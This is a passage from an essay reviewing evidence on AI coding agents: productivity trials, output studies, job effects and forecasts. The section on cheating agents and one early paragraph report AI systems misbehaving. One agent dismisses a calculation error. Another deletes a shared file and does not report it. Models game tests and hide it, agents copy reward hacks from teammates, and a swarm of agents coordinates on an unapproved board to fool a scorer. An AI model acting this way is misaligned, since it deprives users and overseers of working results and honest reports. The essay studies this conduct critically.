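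A project by Noam Brown shows that programmers who let agents write their code still need to check it. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent six years of a PhD making poker programs, used the Christmas break to build a solver for the river, the last round of betting. He made one version with OpenAI's Codex and another with Claude Code. As a sanity check, he asked Claude Code what a player with $100 in the pot could expect from always folding. The correct answer is a loss of $100, but Claude Code's algorithm gave a loss of $93. When Brown said this was strange, the agent replied that $93 was close to $100, so it was probably fine.

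It was a bug in how the algorithm handled blockers, the cards in one player's hand that the opponent therefore cannot hold. The agent acknowledged this only when Brown asked about blockers specifically. He found Codex not much better. He wrote that both tools let him work much faster but that he couldn't fully trust them, and he doubted that many other people could have finished the solver this way. A 7% error in a calculation does not crash a program or spoil a demonstration, so a user without Brown's knowledge might have released the solver with the bug in it.

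A commenter on the forum LessWrong described damage that built up gradually. He was building a moderately complicated app with Opus 4.5 and had no doubt that the model sped him up, mainly by answering questions about tools and design. But when he let Claude Code write the program, he said, it left something behind almost every time it acted, such as an unnecessary function or a safeguard against a situation that could never arise. If it tried three fixes for a bug, remains of the first two might stay in the code. He learned to give it small pieces of work and, when one went wrong, to discard the result and start again with smaller pieces. Another commenter said that the features Claude Code wrote worked as well as his own would have, but that he usually rewrote them in half as many lines.

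Mowshowitz had both experiences in the same few weeks. When he used Claude Code to build a browser extension for formatting and publishing his posts, almost everything worked on the first or second try, and he mostly stopped looking at the code. He also tried to rebuild an old system for setting betting odds. He made quick progress at first, but after enough things went wrong, he concluded that the system was too sensitive to mistakes to build without close attention. He would notice a broken extension at once and lose only a few minutes, whereas wrong odds look the same as right ones until somebody bets against them.

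Lambert also found models much easier to use for building from scratch than for adding to the code of an established product, which has strict standards and many users. Wrigley's advice is safest for the people he mostly taught, who are building something new and will be the first to notice if it fails, and riskier for an engineer at a bank.

### Agents that cheat

Brown's agent seems to have made an honest mistake. Agents also cheat, by satisfying the test for a task without doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

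The table's last column gives the chance of at least one cheat in twenty tasks, assuming the tasks are independent and as easy to cheat on as Gray Swan's.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | At least one cheat in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 95% |
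| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | nearly 100% |

The test uses only 25 scenarios, so the rates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the uncertainty range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Ordinary work may also offer fewer chances to cheat than the test does. But the differences between models are very large, and "trust the model" is much better advice for the model in the first row than for the one in the last.

Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for watching it work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

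Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model has sorted by severity. About 79% describe no damage or a loss that the user could recover. Another 17% describe losses that took real effort or money to recover, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, since people rarely post about tasks that went well. They do suggest that most failures do little lasting damage, as Wrigley's advice assumes, and that a few are very serious.

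The evidence is worse for swarms. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' submissions, much as agents with a chatroom.md can read each other's messages. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated too. In experiments that changed only the cheat's label, most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

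All the agents can therefore learn one agent's shortcut from the same shared file that stops two of them from editing the same code. Marking the shortcut as wrong is not enough, so somebody has to keep it out of the file, which is hard when swarms work overnight, as Wrigley suggests. Faisal reports an extreme case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

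According to notes Willison published in 2026, an AI agent lands 65% of the product engineering pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code team. The team increasingly leaves the outer layers of the product to automated review, but people still review critical changes.

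## What studies found about speed, output and jobs

In December 2024 Wrigley wrote that o1 pro had doubled his output, and by July 2025 he was using the figure "10x" to describe his methods. The studies below measured other programmers, some of whom used the tools he recommended, but none tested him or his workflows. So they can show how plausible claims like his are, but not whether he was right about himself.

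### The July 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 and published it that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use it. This prevented them from saving AI for the tasks that suited it, which could have biased the comparison.

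When the developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Wrigley had called Cursor with 3.5 Sonnet a technical cofounder.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The sample was small, and the uncertainty range runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is much less certain than the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times.

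The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the real times (about 0.6), so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading the model's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it also seemed to take less time.

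Wrigley's "saved me 2 hours" is the same kind of estimate. The programmers in the trial needed about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If Wrigley's claim of doubled output was off by the same factor, his output actually rose by about a third. There is no particular reason to think his error was that large, or even in that direction, but programmers with more than a decade of experience can evidently make errors of that size.

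The trial is weaker evidence against what he taught beginners. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on them for about five years, so they were already fast and knew unwritten rules that the model had no access to. A new application built on a starter template has few files and no history, so the model is likely to miss less. It may also help more, because the owner may never have used the application's libraries. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with a substantial speedup on small new projects.

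One participant thought the trial had missed some of the best cases for AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, he said he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He had also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to package for a study. He warned that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

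### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers returned from the first experiment, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18%. The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4%. The ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have slowed either group slightly.

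METR considers these numbers unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

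A few missing tasks like that can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI. Together they take 18 hours without AI and 16.2 with it. If a tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the totals become 38 hours and 18.2, and the time saved rises from 10% to 52%. If the developer keeps that task out of the study, the researchers measure only the 10% saving.

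This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Other problems make them hard to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and didn't know how many hours to report, and one never finished any of the tasks he had to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism community's forum, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer. Its overall estimate was 20%, far below 10x, even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. However, no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks that developers didn't submit.

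Asking people directly is cheaper, and METR (2026) did so in a May survey. METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, because people can finish more work that is less valuable. It called surveys flawed but useful, and said their most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

### Much more code, slightly more software

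Measuring how much programmers produce avoids the problems with timing them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing new users with developers from the same week would have been misleading because some of those developers were probably using AI privately.

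The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code run locally) and agents that work alone until they finish.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
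| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A developer counting commits could honestly report nearly tripling their output, while a customer would see 30% more new versions. Lines of code are the worst measure, because an agent can write five lines where one would do.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking numbers to the human work that remains at each stage. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether the product is ready and fix what users dislike. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. This measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value of 0.25 is close to zero, at which the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

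The effect is easiest to see in a single stage. Let *A* be the amount of code arriving and *H* the human effort available to deal with it, both starting at 1 and, as a simplification, equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the code increases 17-fold, output rises by 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code would not raise it above that. After the first doubling, output can rise much further only if human effort increases or AI takes over some of the human part.

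Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. The 30% figure therefore comes from autocomplete and agents working alongside a person.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which. Either way, most new sellers lack the contacts that Wrigley's friend with the invoicing app had.

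However, the study would almost entirely miss one of Wrigley's own examples, the tools he built for himself to replace seven subscriptions. Software like that may never be released publicly or appear in an app store, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover internal software. If AI mainly helps people make small tools for themselves, the 30% figure understates the benefit.

### A company that tried to double its output

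In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, so the company met its target in the tenth month. But some of that rise might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the method attributes an increase of about 36% to AI, rather than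 50%. By this method, AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. In the simplest model, the average gain since adoption was 42%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave estimates of 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider the company unusually well suited to AI, so the gain at a typical firm should be smaller.

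The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not appear to be gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain grew with practice, from about 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine. This supports Wrigley's view that people should take the time to learn the tools, but it fits less well with his claim of doubled output after 48 hours with o1 pro. The models were also improving during those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from the company's other changes.

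Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Becker and colleagues had suspected such a difference between new and old code, though the newer code also used more modern technology, which may account for part of it.

The company was in effect testing Wrigley's later advice to supervise the agent less closely. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This is evidence that a company can supervise less without an immediate collapse in quality. But a team undoes a change only when somebody notices a problem, and a missing ownership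 check on a delete button, like the one in Wrigley's sample code, could go unnoticed for years.

Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The monthly spending is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but a company that counts only merged pull requests would overlook it.

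### What agents can do in late 2026

Most of these measurements describe tools that have since been replaced. METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025, while the first trial was running. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, so they were long for the models of the day. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the subject of Wrigley's long essay, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure is very rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

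*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no guide to what agents can do now, though it is still good evidence about how people judge their own speed.

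Since hardly anyone will work without AI any more, METR has also started comparing one model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone got the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. The pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI, but a gain of 1.8 times from changing the model makes Wrigley's "2x" look much less extravagant than it did in 2024.

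AI models' judgment has improved less than their coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model to code by running its code and rewarding it when the code works as required, but no such automatic check exists for a good research idea. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

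### "Learn to code!" and the job market

Wrigley argued that people should learn to code because it would make Devin more useful to them. The studies tend to support this argument. At the company studied by He and colleagues, code review became the bottleneck, and reviewers have to be able to read code. Managers gained the most from adopting AI, at about 86%. Many of them had shipped little code before, presumably because they knew enough to direct an agent but had lacked the time to write code themselves.

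In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers that age fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes at each employer. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The economists suggested that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates know, more easily than know-how gained through experience.

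Other factors could explain the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began cutting back. A US tax change that took effect that year also made companies spread the cost of software development over several years instead of deducting it at once. The timing fits these causes fairly well, because the decline began when AI coding tools were still mostly autocomplete, which could hardly have replaced a junior developer.

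Adjusting for each employer answers part of this objection. If high interest rates make a bank hire fewer people of every kind, comparing occupations within the bank cancels out the effect. The pattern also held when the researchers excluded technology companies, so pandemic over-hiring in that industry can't fully explain it. But a bank that cancelled software projects because of high interest rates, and therefore hired fewer junior programmers, would still look like a bank replacing them with AI. There were probably several causes, with AI's share growing as the tools improved. The records end four months before Opus 4.5, so they provide little evidence about the effect of agents that can finish a day's work.

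Eastwood reports that Demirer, in his advice to managers, sees smaller teams as an obvious first step, since each developer now produces more. What happens next is hard to predict, because a company could then employ fewer developers or keep them all and run more teams. The outcome depends on how much more software its customers want, and the app store figures give little sign that they want much more.

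Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18% of their students and graduate programs lost 27%. The declines reflect students' expectations about jobs, which may be wrong. If many students stay away and demand recovers, those who followed Wrigley's advice in 2026 could face less competition when they graduate. Still, in March 2024 Wrigley replied cheerfully to someone who feared that companies would choose Devin over people, and for a beginner looking for a first job, that fear was more reasonable than he allowed.

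### Wrigley's dated forecasts

After the Manus launch, Wrigley forecast much faster agents working in swarms of thousands. The deadline for that forecast falls between March 2027 and March 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. The part about swarms looks likely, because about 1,200 OpenAI agents were already exchanging messages in July 2026, though without permission. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, by March 2028. That trend may not continue, and a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean faster agents.

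Wrigley also expected 2026 to be a big year for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. This seems right, though "a big year" is so vague that the prediction would have been hard to get wrong. In late 2025 he judged the ability not ready for production, and Devin now uses it routinely to check the programs it builds.

Wrigley's suggestion that Anthropic might pass OpenAI in valuation by early 2027 is easier to check. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI put its own value at $852 billion when it closed a funding round in March 2026. A private valuation and a stock market value from eight months later are not strictly comparable, and Anthropic's shares have been volatile. Even so, OpenAI's value would have had to more than double after March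 for it to be ahead on the day Anthropic listed.
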